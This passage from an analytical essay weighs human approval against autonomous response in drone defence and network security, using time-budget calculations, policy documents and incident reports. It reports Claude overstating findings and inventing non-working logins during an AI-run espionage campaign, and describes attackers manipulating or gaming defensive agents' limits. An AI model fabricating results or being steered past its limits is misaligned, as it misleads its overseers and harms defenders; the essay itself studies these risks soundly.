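Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if false, and policymakers choose the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. The migration error was outside the domain but broke none of the due-care conditions. If all three weights are 1 and the intervention probability was 0.9, the score is 1 + 0.1 + 0 = 1.1. The same action inside the domain would have scored 0.1. Most of the score comes from the company's failure to give the software the migration schedule, so investigators know to look there first. The score is not meant to set damages.

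This partly answers the argument that nobody is accountable when a machine acts alone, since someone signed the limits and someone was supposed to supply the schedule. It is a better answer for a company's outage than for a death, because a court trying a commander for a war crime has to decide what the commander intended, and the score does not include intent.

None of this is evidence that the scheme works in practice. Kang and colleagues describe their evaluation as scenario analysis, not a measurement of any working security operations centre. The most useful things to measure would be whether the logs are complete, whether staff can override the software in time and whether the rollback succeeds, all of which the scenario assumes.

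### Limits that come before the attack

The commander has to set the limits before seeing the attack. Suppose the guns may fire without approval only at small, low objects from the north, and the enemy sends twelve of its twenty drones from the south. Under the directive, the guns should refer these drones to the officer, who needs 120 seconds for twelve decisions and has only 60. The commander could have permitted fire in every direction, but then the guns could also have fired at a helicopter coming from the south.

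Narrow limits leave more actions waiting for human approval, while broad ones allow more mistakes that nobody foresaw. No choice of limits removes this problem, but better information reduces it. A commander could authorise fire in all directions while air traffic control confirms that the airspace is empty, and in only one direction once a helicopter has taken off. Kang and colleagues' exception for severe ransomware works in a similar way. Such conditions let the limits change with the situation without a new human decision, provided the information is correct.

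### Information that goes out of date

In a military example from Just Security, a reconnaissance aircraft finds a formation of enemy tanks, and twenty minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones at it. The formation is specific enough to count as a target that a person selected. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, and whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible if the drones hit something unlawful.

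The second scenario from Kang and colleagues is a cyber equivalent. Many organisations require staff to log in with one-time codes that depend on the exact time. Maintenance leaves the clocks slightly wrong, so the codes fail. The security software, which has no information about the maintenance, treats the burst of failed logins as an attack using stolen passwords and cancels every login in the organisation.

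They propose reducing the software's authority whenever the clocks disagree or a maintenance notice is active. It can then advise, or take smaller steps such as slowing down login attempts or asking for extra proof of identity. These smaller steps are an underrated part of the middle position, because a slower login delays an honest employee by a minute and still obstructs an attacker while a person investigates.

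But if missing information always sends the software back to its advisory state, an attacker can slow it down by disrupting that information. An intruder can make every isolation wait for an analyst by disabling the migration schedule or, less conspicuously, by adding a false migration to it. Kang and colleagues recognise that attackers may target the safeguards, so the schedule needs as much protection as the servers.

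### Earning and losing autonomy

Mistakes in setting the limits are less dangerous under graduated autonomy, which expands the software's authority in steps, as the five countries' cyber agencies recommend. The water company could begin with shadow mode, then let the software isolate laptops, and later some servers. Kang and colleagues would suspend the software's authority after repeated false alarms on the same kind of asset, or after a rehearsed rollback that failed or took too long. Ghanem would have a named person decide on each expansion and keep a record of who decided.

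A record of 100 correct isolations can't rule out an error rate of nearly 3%, because software that is wrong 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of making no mistakes in 100 isolations (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). That error rate may be acceptable for laptops, but not for pump servers. The record also comes mostly from ordinary days, and success against accidental infections doesn't show how the software will perform against an attacker who has studied it.

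### Attackers who learn the limits

An attacker who knows the software's limits can work around them. If the software isolates any laptop that changes more than 100 files a minute, ransomware that changes 90 a minute can encrypt 43,200 files in an eight-hour night. If the software may never isolate a pump server by itself, the attacker can start with the pump servers and keep working until the analyst responds.

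Attackers can also make the software do harm within its limits. Someone who imitates ransomware on 300 laptops could get the software to disconnect all of them and close the office, even though each disconnection would be permitted and reversible. A cap on the total number of disconnections would limit the damage, and Kang and colleagues list the lack of a cap as one of the failures in their login scenario. But an attacker who knows that the software may disconnect only 50 machines an hour can use up that allowance with 50 false alarms before starting the real attack.

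Ghanem's rule is meant to allow for this by giving software less freedom when an attacker can influence its inputs. Read literally, the rule contradicts itself when isolating a server is urgent and easily reversed, but an attacker can shape the evidence and no independent check exists. The first two conditions allow the software to act alone, while the last two allow it only to advise. Ghanem's own list of examples lets the software isolate a live server when restoration works. That is reasonable for one server, but less so when it is the 300th machine isolated in an hour.

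The best reply is to let the limits change during an attack. Once the software reaches its allowance, it can pass the remaining cases to a person and switch to smaller steps, and the company can check for slow changes over a whole night as well as fast ones over a minute. Keeping the exact numbers secret also helps, which may be one reason the Pentagon says so little about its weapons. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the limits work. A company could publish the kinds of limit it uses and withhold the numbers, though an intruder who has spent weeks inside the network may be able to read the numbers anyway.

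## The case for letting machines respond without waiting for a person

Attackers who can't beat the guns or the software can still strike where a response needs a person's approval, by sending drones from an unexpected direction or starting ransomware on the pump servers. Supporters of the most permissive position would remove that requirement. The guns and jammers could engage all twenty drones from any direction, and the security software could cut off a pump server at three in the morning. People would still decide how to build and test these systems and when to switch them on, but nobody would need to approve a response, and nobody could stop one before it took effect.

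An opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, a US news site on national security, makes one of the fuller cases for letting machines respond without waiting for a person. It argues that people should keep making most defence decisions, and that machines should take over only those where the difference in speed between attack and defence determines who wins. The essay starts with cyber defence because mistakes there put fewer lives at risk, and it rejects both full autonomy and full human control as general rules.

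The case combines three claims: a defender who waits for a person loses, human review under pressure adds little but delay, and machines may make fewer mistakes than tired people. Each claim needs its own evidence because they support different policies. If only the claim about speed is true, machines should act sooner despite making more mistakes, whereas the claim about mistakes would by itself justify letting them take over even when there is plenty of time to ask a person.

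### The defender who waits loses

Military writers often describe decision-making as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. AI can shorten the first two steps to almost nothing, but The Cipher Brief essay points out that the cycle still runs at human speed if a person makes the decision. Suppose the base's software takes one second each to observe, orient and act, and the officer takes ten seconds to decide. The cycle takes 13 seconds, and even infinitely fast software would only reduce it to ten seconds. An opponent whose software takes one second for each of the four steps can complete three cycles in those 13 seconds.

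A defender can be slower than the attacker and still win. If a drone is a minute away, a 13-second response is fast enough, however quickly the drone's own software works. Against a single attack, waiting for a person makes the defence fail only if the person's decision takes longer than the time budget. This budget is the time between detecting the attack and the last moment at which a response still works, minus the time the response itself takes.

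Relative speed matters more when the attacker keeps adapting. If an intruder's software changes its method every five minutes and an analyst takes seven minutes to approve each countermeasure, every countermeasure arrives too late. This is the strongest argument from speed, and it applies better to networks than to drones already in flight.

The essay's main evidence is about software flaws. It cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker, which indicates that the average time between a flaw's disclosure and the first observed attack fell from a year in about 2021 to less than a day in 2026. Slow repairs have clearly become more dangerous, but approval may not be what makes them slow. If the water company takes three days to test and install a repair, and an analyst takes half an hour to approve it, skipping the approval saves less than 1% of the time. Approval becomes the main delay only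 after the company has automated testing and installation.

Supporters also argue that rivals won't wait for human approval. The White House memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, asserts that competitors already use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". The Congressional Research Service says the United States may develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. This would justify removing people from a particular defence only if removing people from their attacks gave rivals an advantage against that defence. The memorandum gives no example of this.

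An AI agent's mistakes also do more harm to a defender than to an attacker. An intruder whose agent breaks the wrong machine loses little, because the machine belongs to someone else, but a water company whose agent disconnects the wrong machine may cut off water to its own city. So even if it makes sense for attackers to let their agents run unsupervised, it doesn't follow that defenders should do the same.

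### The Army's exercise

The US Army discussed the problem at its AI Table Top Exercise 2.0, a half-day event at the Pentagon on 27 April 2026. Senior executives from 14 technology companies attended, along with officials from the Army and US Cyber Command, according to the Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). The Special Competitive Studies Project, an independent organisation, designed the exercise.

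The scenario was set in 2027, after a crisis in the Indo-Pacific had escalated into a cyber war against American military networks. An adversary was using AI to launch repeated attacks that adapted to the Army's defences, arguably too fast for human defenders to keep up. Each executive suggested how to handle the conflict, and military officers and officials then asked questions. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* explains that nobody simulated the fighting move by move.

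The discussion produced no definitive answers, but Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, wrote down 19 points to work on, none of which was a product. The most important was to decide how much risk the Army should accept from AI agents, and Eubank told the staff to work out a "risk acceptance continuum". Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's principal cyber adviser, suggested that the Army might accept more risk under heavy attack in wartime than in peacetime.

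Eubank also said that using AI only to help human defenders would leave the Army "more behind than we believe", according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026). The participants discussed which processes the Army could eventually automate completely. The Army planned to have two cyber defence units test some existing commercial tools, and to run trials of 30 to 90 days.

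The exercise cannot show that real attacks outpace people, because the organisers wrote that advantage into the scenario. It was also a discussion, so it could not measure how many attacks a faster defence would stop or how many healthy machines it would disconnect. The companies' support for automation isn't surprising, since the organisers had asked for AI tools that would help and several of the companies, including CrowdStrike, Darktrace and SentinelOne, sell security software.

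A more informative exercise would repeat the same attacks on a copy of an Army network under different approval rules. It would include harmless maintenance that looks like an attack, and count the damage from both intrusions and mistaken responses. The trials with the two units could supply some of this evidence if the Army records the tools' mistakes as carefully as their successes.

The participants also explored how to lure and manipulate an enemy's AI agents. If the Army can do this, its enemies presumably can too, and Eubank told reporters that the Army was at a "very nascent stage" of learning to defend its own AI. This is a problem for the risk continuum, because agents would have the most freedom in wartime, when enemies would try hardest to deceive them.

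### Review that only adds delay

The Cipher Brief essay argues that if human reviewers redo the AI's analysis, they lose most of the time it saved, and if they don't, they can only check whether its answer looks plausible. Under pressure, the essay argues, this check becomes rubber-stamping, which slows the defence down without making it safer.

The dilemma is slightly oversimplified, because checking an answer can be much quicker than producing it. An officer who can't reconstruct how software classified a radar track can still see in two seconds that the track matches a helicopter whose pilot has just been on the radio. The essay accepts that reviewers catch some obvious errors and that their corrections help engineers improve the system. So the claim holds only if reviewers have too little time, skill or independent information to catch many errors, and the delay does more harm than the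 few errors they catch would have done.

The essay offers two examples. The first is Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli military used to generate lists of targets in Gaza. +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that operators, under extreme pressure to strike quickly, approved targets they could not meaningfully verify. The second does not involve AI. ProPublica reported in 2025 that Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain US government cloud systems, and hired American "digital escorts" to enter the engineers' changes. The escorts often didn't understand what they were entering.

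Both examples show that approval can become a formality, but not that it has to. Microsoft could have hired escorts with more skill. The Israeli operators were choosing targets to strike, not answering incoming missiles, so their commanders could presumably have given them more time.

Opponents of military AI make the same observation but draw the opposite conclusion. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The essay recommends slowing the targeting down until people can check it, narrowing what the system does, or admitting that the decision is autonomous and designing controls to suit.

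A base under attack can't slow the drones down, so it can only put more officers on duty, give them less to judge, or let the guns fire without their approval. The case for removing human review is therefore much stronger for saturation attacks than for planned strikes.

### Fewer mistakes than tired people

An analyst ten hours into a night shift will probably miss things that software would notice. The essay says AI already outperforms people at some narrow tasks, and the White House memorandum says AI can enable precise operations that minimise harm to civilians. Neither compares human and machine error rates for the decisions in dispute.

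A fair comparison would give people and machines the same cases at the pace of a real attack, including some that an enemy had designed to fool them. It would also have to weigh mistakes by the harm they cause. If, in 1,000 decisions each, a tired analyst wrongly disconnects ten laptops and the software wrongly disconnects two pump servers, the software has probably done more harm despite making fewer mistakes.

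To justify removing people altogether, the software would also have to do better than any affordable arrangement that includes them. Doing better than a tired analyst is not enough, because the company could shorten the shifts or ask the analyst to look only at cases where two detection programs disagree.

The essay concedes that the evidence needed to trust most of these systems does not yet exist, and that building it "cannot be skipped because the adversary is moving fast". The strongest argument for removing people at present is therefore about speed, and anyone who acts on it should expect some mistakes that a person would have caught.

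### Who answers for the result

When no person approves each response, safety and accountability have to come from earlier decisions. When a rifle shot hits the wrong person, investigators examine the shooter, and when a satellite-guided bomb hits a school, they examine whoever chose the coordinates. The Cipher Brief essay argues that if an operator can't meaningfully check an AI system's decisions, more responsibility belongs to its developers and testers, the commanders who set its authority and the policymakers who approved it.

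This is fairer than blaming an officer who had three seconds to decide. It also gives the people who can prevent mistakes in advance a reason to do so. But each of them can blame the others, so the arrangement would work better if each signed for something specific beforehand. The testers could sign for the measured error rate, for example, and the commander for the state of the airspace when the guns were switched on.

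The Pentagon divides responsibility differently. The defence official who spoke to NOTUS said that the operator and the commanders above them are responsible for using AI lawfully, and that the software is not. Software can't be held responsible, but the official's answer leaves out the people who wrote and tested it. It also still holds the operator responsible, who according to the essay is least able to prevent the error.

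### Memorandum 11

NSPM-11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, directs national security agencies to adopt AI faster, remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and buy advanced models from several suppliers. It doesn't authorise weapons to fire without approval. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 directive, found more continuity than change in the memo (Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*).

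The memorandum also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results, and to correct it when necessary. The definition sets no deadline for the correction, so an officer who switches off a gun after it fires at the helicopter has still monitored the outcome and taken corrective action. The existing directive is stricter about operator-supervised weapons, because it requires that operators be able to intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable.

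The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz connect these provisions to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

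The restriction makes sense for a base under attack, which shouldn't lose its guns because a supplier objects to how the armed forces use them, or because an enemy has broken into the supplier's network. But it also means that if the supplier discovers at midnight that its latest update confuses helicopters with drones, it can't correct the software until an official agrees. The government can still keep its own stop control, though it needs somebody on duty who can understand the supplier's warning and act on it.

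The memorandum ordered the defence secretary to update Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, within 90 days, or by 3 September 2026, and then to review it every year. The memorandum gives little detail about the new text, except that the text should ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and that the text should follow the memorandum's other policies.

Oddly, the rules for autonomous weapons were due a month before the testing methods that should help to make those weapons safe. Defence and intelligence officials had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. The annual reviews could align the rules with the testing methods, but weapons fielded in the meantime would not benefit.

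### Senator Gallego's objection

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum. He warned that weaker safeguards and rushed reviews could lead autonomous weapons to kill American or allied troops, or civilians in countries that host American bases. The United States could lose access to a base or the right to fly over a country after such an incident. That would give adversaries a reason to cause one by manipulating a system that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly.

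Suppose the base is in an allied country, and an enemy flies a drone close behind the medical helicopter so that the guns hit both. The host government may close the base even though the drone did not damage it. A faster response doesn't help against an attack designed to provoke one, and the enemy can keep trying different approaches until one fools the software.

Gallego gave no example of such an attack, and asked whether the Pentagon had assessed the risk. An enemy could fool a human approver too. Still, the argument weakens the case for speed, which assumes that the enemy wants to get past the defence. Gallego also asked how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire, whether it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm. He wanted answers by 26 June, but had received none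 when NOTUS interviewed him the week after he sent the letter.

The administration had already given its general answer in the memorandum, which says that systems must be controllable and commanders accountable. The White House's *Fact Sheet* calls accountability "a central pillar" of its policy. Accountability gives a commander a reason to be careful, but recognising a weapon that an enemy can manipulate requires testing it against people who are trying to do so. The memorandum does require testing, so the disagreement is largely about whether the Pentagon can do enough of it at the speed the White House wants.

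### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth put more emphasis on speed on 30 September, when he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to help the armed forces adopt drones and robots quickly. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that it would bring operators, engineers and companies together to keep adapting equipment to the fighting.

The Autonomous Warfare Command doesn't exist yet. An internal Pentagon memo of 30 November set deadlines of 7 January for sending the president a nominee to lead it and 1 October 2027 for it to begin operating. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) notes that a new command of this kind needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act.

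The announced plans don't change who approves a shot. After the Army's exercise, Eubank distinguished between human speed, machine speed and organisational speed, and the command is mainly an attempt to improve organisational speed. An armed force could buy better guns in three months instead of three years and still require an officer to approve each target.

Faster adaptation would nevertheless make the safeguards harder to apply. The existing directive requires a new review when a weapon's algorithms change substantially. If engineers changed the guns' recognition software every two weeks, they would produce 26 versions a year, and the Pentagon would have to decide which needed a review. Skipping reviews could let a dangerous error through, but a slow review could leave the guns running software the enemy had already learned to fool.

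## How much time a coordinated attack leaves for a human decision

A review of weapon software can take months, but the officer at the base has to decide while the drones are in the air. The earlier examples assumed the officer had a minute. The actual time available, or time budget, depends on how early the base detects the drones and how long its response takes.

### Twenty drones at three kilometres

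Suppose the base's radar detects the twenty drones at 3 km, and they fly at 50 metres a second (180 km/h). They will arrive in 60 seconds. Software takes 10 seconds to identify them, and an interceptor (a small missile) takes 15 seconds to reach its target. Counting both as part of the response, the time budget is

$$B = \frac{d}{v} - t_{identify} - t_{intercept} = \frac{3000}{50} - 10 - 15 = 35 \text{ seconds}$$

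An operator who needs 8 seconds per drone can decide on only four of the twenty, because a fifth decision would take until 40 seconds, and the drones reach the base before then. The other sixteen arrive before anyone has decided about them. The base needs five operators, each deciding on four drones, to cover all twenty.

The 8 seconds is an assumption, and an uncertain officer may well need longer. The calculation is still useful because it shows which changes help.

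| Change | Time budget | Decisions per operator | Operators needed for 20 drones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35 s | 4 | 5 |
| Radar detects the drones at 6 km | 95 s | 11 | 2 |
| Radar detects the drones at 9.25 km | 160 s | 20 | 1 |
| Interceptors must hit 500 m from the base | 25 s | 3 | 7 |
| Each decision takes 12 seconds | 35 s | 2 | 10 |
| Drones fly at 100 m/s | 5 s | 0 | No number is enough |
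| One approval covers the whole raid | 35 s | 1, for all 20 drones | 1 |
| A commander approves before the raid | 35 s | None needed | 1, to watch for exceptions |

Doubling the radar's range nearly triples the number of decisions there is time for, because identification and interception still take 25 seconds. Each extra decision takes 8 seconds, in which the drones cover 400 metres. A better radar in the same place may not detect the drones earlier, since small drones can fly low behind trees and hills, but a sensor a few kilometres in front of the base might.

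Extra operators can handle more drones at once, but each decision still takes just as long. Against drones flying at 100 metres a second, fifty operators would fail just as one would, because none could finish an 8-second decision in 5 seconds. Extra operators are also expensive, since keeping five posts staffed around the clock takes 21 people working 40 hours a week, before allowing for leave. If dividing up the drones adds 2 seconds to each decision, each operator can handle only three drones, and the base needs seven operators on duty instead of five.

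The raid overwhelms the operators because the drones arrive together. Russia sent an average of 170 drones a day against Ukraine in October 2025, or one every eight and a half minutes. If they had arrived at that rate and in one place, a single operator would have had ample time to consider each one. Whether people can keep up therefore depends much more on how many drones arrive within the time available for a decision than on the daily total.

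### One approval for many targets

If one approval covers the whole raid, the operator has all 35 seconds to decide, but must judge whether all twenty objects are hostile drones, which is harder than judging one. If the software mislabels 1% of objects and its errors are independent, the chance that it mislabels at least one of the twenty is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%.

Refusing also becomes much more dangerous. An officer who suspects that one of the twenty objects is the medical helicopter can save it only by letting the other nineteen through. Most officers would presumably approve all twenty, and an investigator would later find that the officer had signed the approval without making a separate judgement about the helicopter.

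A better design would let the officer approve the group and remove individual objects from it. At 8 seconds for each step, approving the group and removing three objects would take 32 seconds. The approval should cover only the objects on the screen when the officer gives it. Otherwise, it would also cover an aircraft that appears 20 seconds later, which nobody has approved.

Approval before the raid uses none of the 35 seconds, and the commander can take hours over it. How much the commander knows about conditions during the raid depends largely on how recent the approval is. If it expires every hour and the commander checks current air traffic before each renewal, it can't be more than an hour out of date. The commander may also have time to give approval after the attack has begun but before it reaches the base. Drones that take off 300 km away and fly at 50 metres a second need 100 minutes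 to arrive, so if someone tracks them on the way, the commander can set limits that fit that particular raid.

### Rockets, missiles and long-range drones

The time a weapon leaves for a human decision depends on its speed and on how far away a sensor can detect it. The figures below are estimates based on typical speeds and distances, except for the warning time in Israel.

| Attack | Detection | Time to impact |
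| --- | --- | --- |
| Rocket from Gaza at the nearby Israeli town of Sderot | Civil defence alarm | 15 seconds |
| Missile flying 5 m above the sea at 700 m/s | Ship's radar, 28 km | 40 seconds |
| The same at 300 m/s, just below the speed of sound | Ship's radar, 28 km | 90 seconds |
| The same at 300 m/s | Radar aircraft, 150 km | 8 minutes |
| Ballistic missile from 1,500 km | Satellite, soon after launch | About 10 minutes |
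| Long-range drone at 50 m/s | Tracking from 300 km | 100 minutes |

The 28 km comes from the curve of the earth, which hides a low missile from a ship however powerful the radar is. With heights in metres, the distance in kilometres is roughly

$$d \approx 4.12\left(\sqrt{h_{radar}} + \sqrt{h_{missile}}\right)$$

A radar 20 metres above the water can first detect a missile flying at 5 metres from about 28 km away. If identification takes 10 seconds and the ship's interceptor takes 25, the crew has almost a minute to decide against the slower missile, enough for seven 8-second decisions, but under 5 seconds against the faster one, which isn't enough for any. A radar aircraft overhead increases the time to decide against the slower missile to nearly eight minutes.

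Ships also carry guns as a last resort. If the gun reaches 2 km, the slower missile crosses that distance in less than 7 seconds, so a crew that waits until the missile is in range has no time to approve the shot. But the captain can switch the gun to automatic when the missile first appears on the radar, more than a minute earlier. The gun then fires without further approval, but a person has still decided to let it fire at this attack.

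The time people have to respond to a ballistic missile depends on when they learn of it. A national headquarters that learns of the launch from a satellite has several minutes to warn cities and alert its missile defences. A battery that can't use the satellite's information has to wait until its own radar detects the warhead. If the radar detects it at 100 km, falling at 2 km a second, the crew has 50 seconds until impact, and the interceptor needs part of that time. Sharing the satellite's information early may give the crew more time than any improvement to their own equipment.

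Short-range rockets leave the least time for a human decision. Even if radar detects the launch some seconds before people hear the alarm, the interceptor's flight takes up most of the available time, and a volley of twenty leaves no time to decide on each rocket separately. A country that can track long-range drones across its territory has over an hour to decide, the longest of these cases, even though they fly no faster than the drones in the raid on the base.

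### How fast intruders move through a network

On a network, the most commonly quoted measure is breakout time, the time an intruder takes to get from the first machine to another. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes, and the fastest at 27 seconds. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) gives earlier averages of 1 hour 58 minutes from CrowdStrike's 2018 report and 48 minutes from its 2025 report.

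Suppose an intruder gets into one laptop at the water company and will break out to another machine after 29 minutes. Monitoring software detects the intrusion after 5 minutes, takes a minute to sort the alert and needs another minute to cut the laptop off. That leaves the analyst 22 minutes to decide whether to approve the cutoff. At 30 seconds per approval, the analyst could handle 44 intrusions that started together. In the 27-second case, the intruder reaches the next machine before the software detects anything, so removing the analyst would not prevent the first breakout unless the company also made detection much faster.

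Between these extremes, there is sometimes time for a human decision. CrowdStrike also recorded an intrusion in which data theft began within four minutes of first access (Salivio, 2026, *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike*). If detection and isolation take a minute each, the analyst has two minutes to decide, which is enough for someone at their desk but not for someone the company has to phone at home. The average time is a poor guide to how often intrusions move this fast, since a few very slow ones can raise it well above the typical case.

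CrowdStrike sells automated defences, so it benefits when customers worry about speed, and it can only time the intrusions it detects. But other companies describe the same trend. Microsoft found that AI had shortened the steps after a break-in, including data theft, from days to minutes (Coker, 2026, *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*). The security company Palo Alto Networks found that the fastest attackers it investigated took 72 minutes to get from first access to stealing data, four times faster than a year earlier.

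AI agents also issue far more commands than human intruders. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Columbus that people at keyboards issue dozens an hour, whereas agents issue about 1,500, or one every 2.4 seconds. In July an agent took 12 minutes and 42 seconds to complete a whole attack on a decoy system that Amazon had set up to attract intruders. An attack on a defended company would probably have taken longer, because a decoy is built to be attacked.

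In one campaign against Argentine healthcare organisations, an agent changed its approach 29 seconds after the defences blocked it, and 17 minutes later it had stolen login data. An analyst approving each new block separately could not have kept up. Disconnecting the affected machine would have taken only one decision, and the analyst would have had up to 17 minutes to make it. When an attacker adapts this quickly, it may be better to ask people for a few large decisions than for many small ones.

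CrowdStrike's president, Michael Sentonas, said in September that with breakout times this short there was "no gap left to measure". That is true of the fastest cases, but the average is 29 minutes. The company's executives still disagree about what should replace breakout time as a measure.

The defenders' response time can matter more than the attackers' speed. On 21 September attackers broke into a system at the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer-run non-profit, and AI agents then carried out the rest of the attack. The institute needed 19 minutes on average to detect the intrusion, but its first response came only after 19 hours, in which staff drew up a plan for containing the attack. Containment then took nine more hours. A ten-minute approval of the plan would have been about 0.6% of those 28 hours. Most of the delay came from getting people together and working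 out what to do, so a plan approved in advance might have saved most of a day.

Software may be well suited to carrying out such a plan. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026), in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, find that defensive agents that learn by trial and error are good at choosing containment actions under time pressure, but handle unfamiliar networks and context poorly. That suggests letting the software isolate the first laptop in the 27-second case and leaving an analyst to decide about the pump servers in the 29-minute case.

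It isn't yet clear how common the fast attacks are. CrowdStrike had already recorded three times as many intrusions by AI agents in the second half of 2026 as in the first. But the security company Rapid7 found that people still ran most of the attacks it tracked (*Human Operators Still Drive Most of Tracked Cyberattacks*). Martin (2026) reported in September that software makers had released patches at record rates since June without a comparable rise in attacks (*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). These findings are compatible if AI agents have so far mostly replaced human intruders rather than added to the total.

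### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the best-documented large campaign. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to target roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributes the group to the Chinese state and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. At peak, Claude made several requests a second.

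However, the attackers kept a human in the loop. Their operators chose the targets, and approved the move from scouting to active intrusion, the use of stolen logins and the final choice of data to steal. Anthropic compares how long the AI and the humans worked in two example operations:

| Stage | AI's work | Human review and approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding a way in and using it | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
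| Searching and copying a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

If the shorter approval times went with the shorter stages, and the longer with the longer, approval took between 3 and 5% of each stage. The group was free to drop human approval entirely but kept it for the most important steps, and this took very little time. Dotterrer and colleagues call the campaign the first documented autonomous cyber attack, which fits the scouting and searching but not all of it.

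Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, such as logins that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. Better models may make this checking less necessary.

The campaign also shows that an agent's speed is a poor measure of how long a defender has to respond. The agent made several requests a second, but each stage lasted hours, so a defender who noticed the scouting early would probably have had time to ask a person before cutting off a server. Scale was the harder problem, since a few operators could run many intrusions in parallel. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, so it can't say how quickly any of the 30 organisations noticed or responded.

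### The UK's hardest test network

Newer models can do much more without human help. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, which imitates that of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike the institute's earlier networks, Zero Energy has no weakness planted for an attacker to find. AISI spent five months building it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design.

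Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. In April, Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish an earlier, weakly defended network, did so in only three of ten attempts.

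The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what the public can do with them. Zorz (2026) notes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the network ran automated protection on its machines but had no security operations centre, and neither people nor AI responded to the intrusion. One of the usual Windows protections was off, the software lacked recent patches, and a configuration error gave the models more access than AISI had intended. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users.

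The test had no defender, so it can't show how long one would have to respond. Fifteen hours is plenty of time for a person to approve an isolation if an alarm comes early enough, but if the first alarm comes ten minutes before the attack finishes, that person has only ten minutes. A useful follow-up would add an analyst to the same network and record when the first alarm came, how long the analyst took to respond and whether the model then changed its approach.

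For saturation, an attack's cost matters more than its speed. At the median price, $100,000 would pay for almost 600 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra. If an attacker could buy runs at this price and aimed each at a different company, one firm monitoring all 600 companies would need 100 hours of analysts' time to spend ten minutes on each attack. With 15.4 hours available, that would take seven analysts working without a break, even though none of the attacks is fast. If detection left only one hour, it would take 100 analysts.

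AI attacks are quickly becoming faster and cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra took little more than a third as long as GPT-6 Astra and cost less than half as much. A security team that tests its approval process against this year's attackers will probably need to test it again next year.

### Decisions that only look urgent

A deadline may come from the attack or from the defender's own organisation. Close-range drone raids, rocket volleys and fast missiles near a ship themselves leave little time for a decision, as do the fastest intrusions when the first machine has to be isolated. Average intrusions and distant missiles detected early leave minutes, if a qualified person is already on duty.

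In planned strikes on buildings, by contrast, the commander usually sets the pace. Checking 100 targets for ten minutes each takes one officer almost 17 hours, or eight officers just over two hours. A commander who allows officers only ten seconds per target has chosen to skip a proper check.

Some strikes have a real deadline. A mobile missile launcher may drive away in ten minutes, and a person an army wants to kill may leave the building. Even then, the officer ordering the strike loses an opportunity by waiting, whereas the officer defending the base may lose the barracks. A target that has been on a list for three days doesn't become urgent because the aircraft is in the air, since somebody could have checked it before take-off.

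Companies also have more time to repair software flaws than the phrase "machine speed" suggests. Rapid7 found that attackers began exploiting serious flaws an average of three days after disclosure. The Zero Day Clock's average is much shorter, perhaps because the two cover different flaws, but even that usually leaves time for a half-hour review. If an attack begins within minutes of disclosure, the company may have to disconnect the affected service before it can test a repair.

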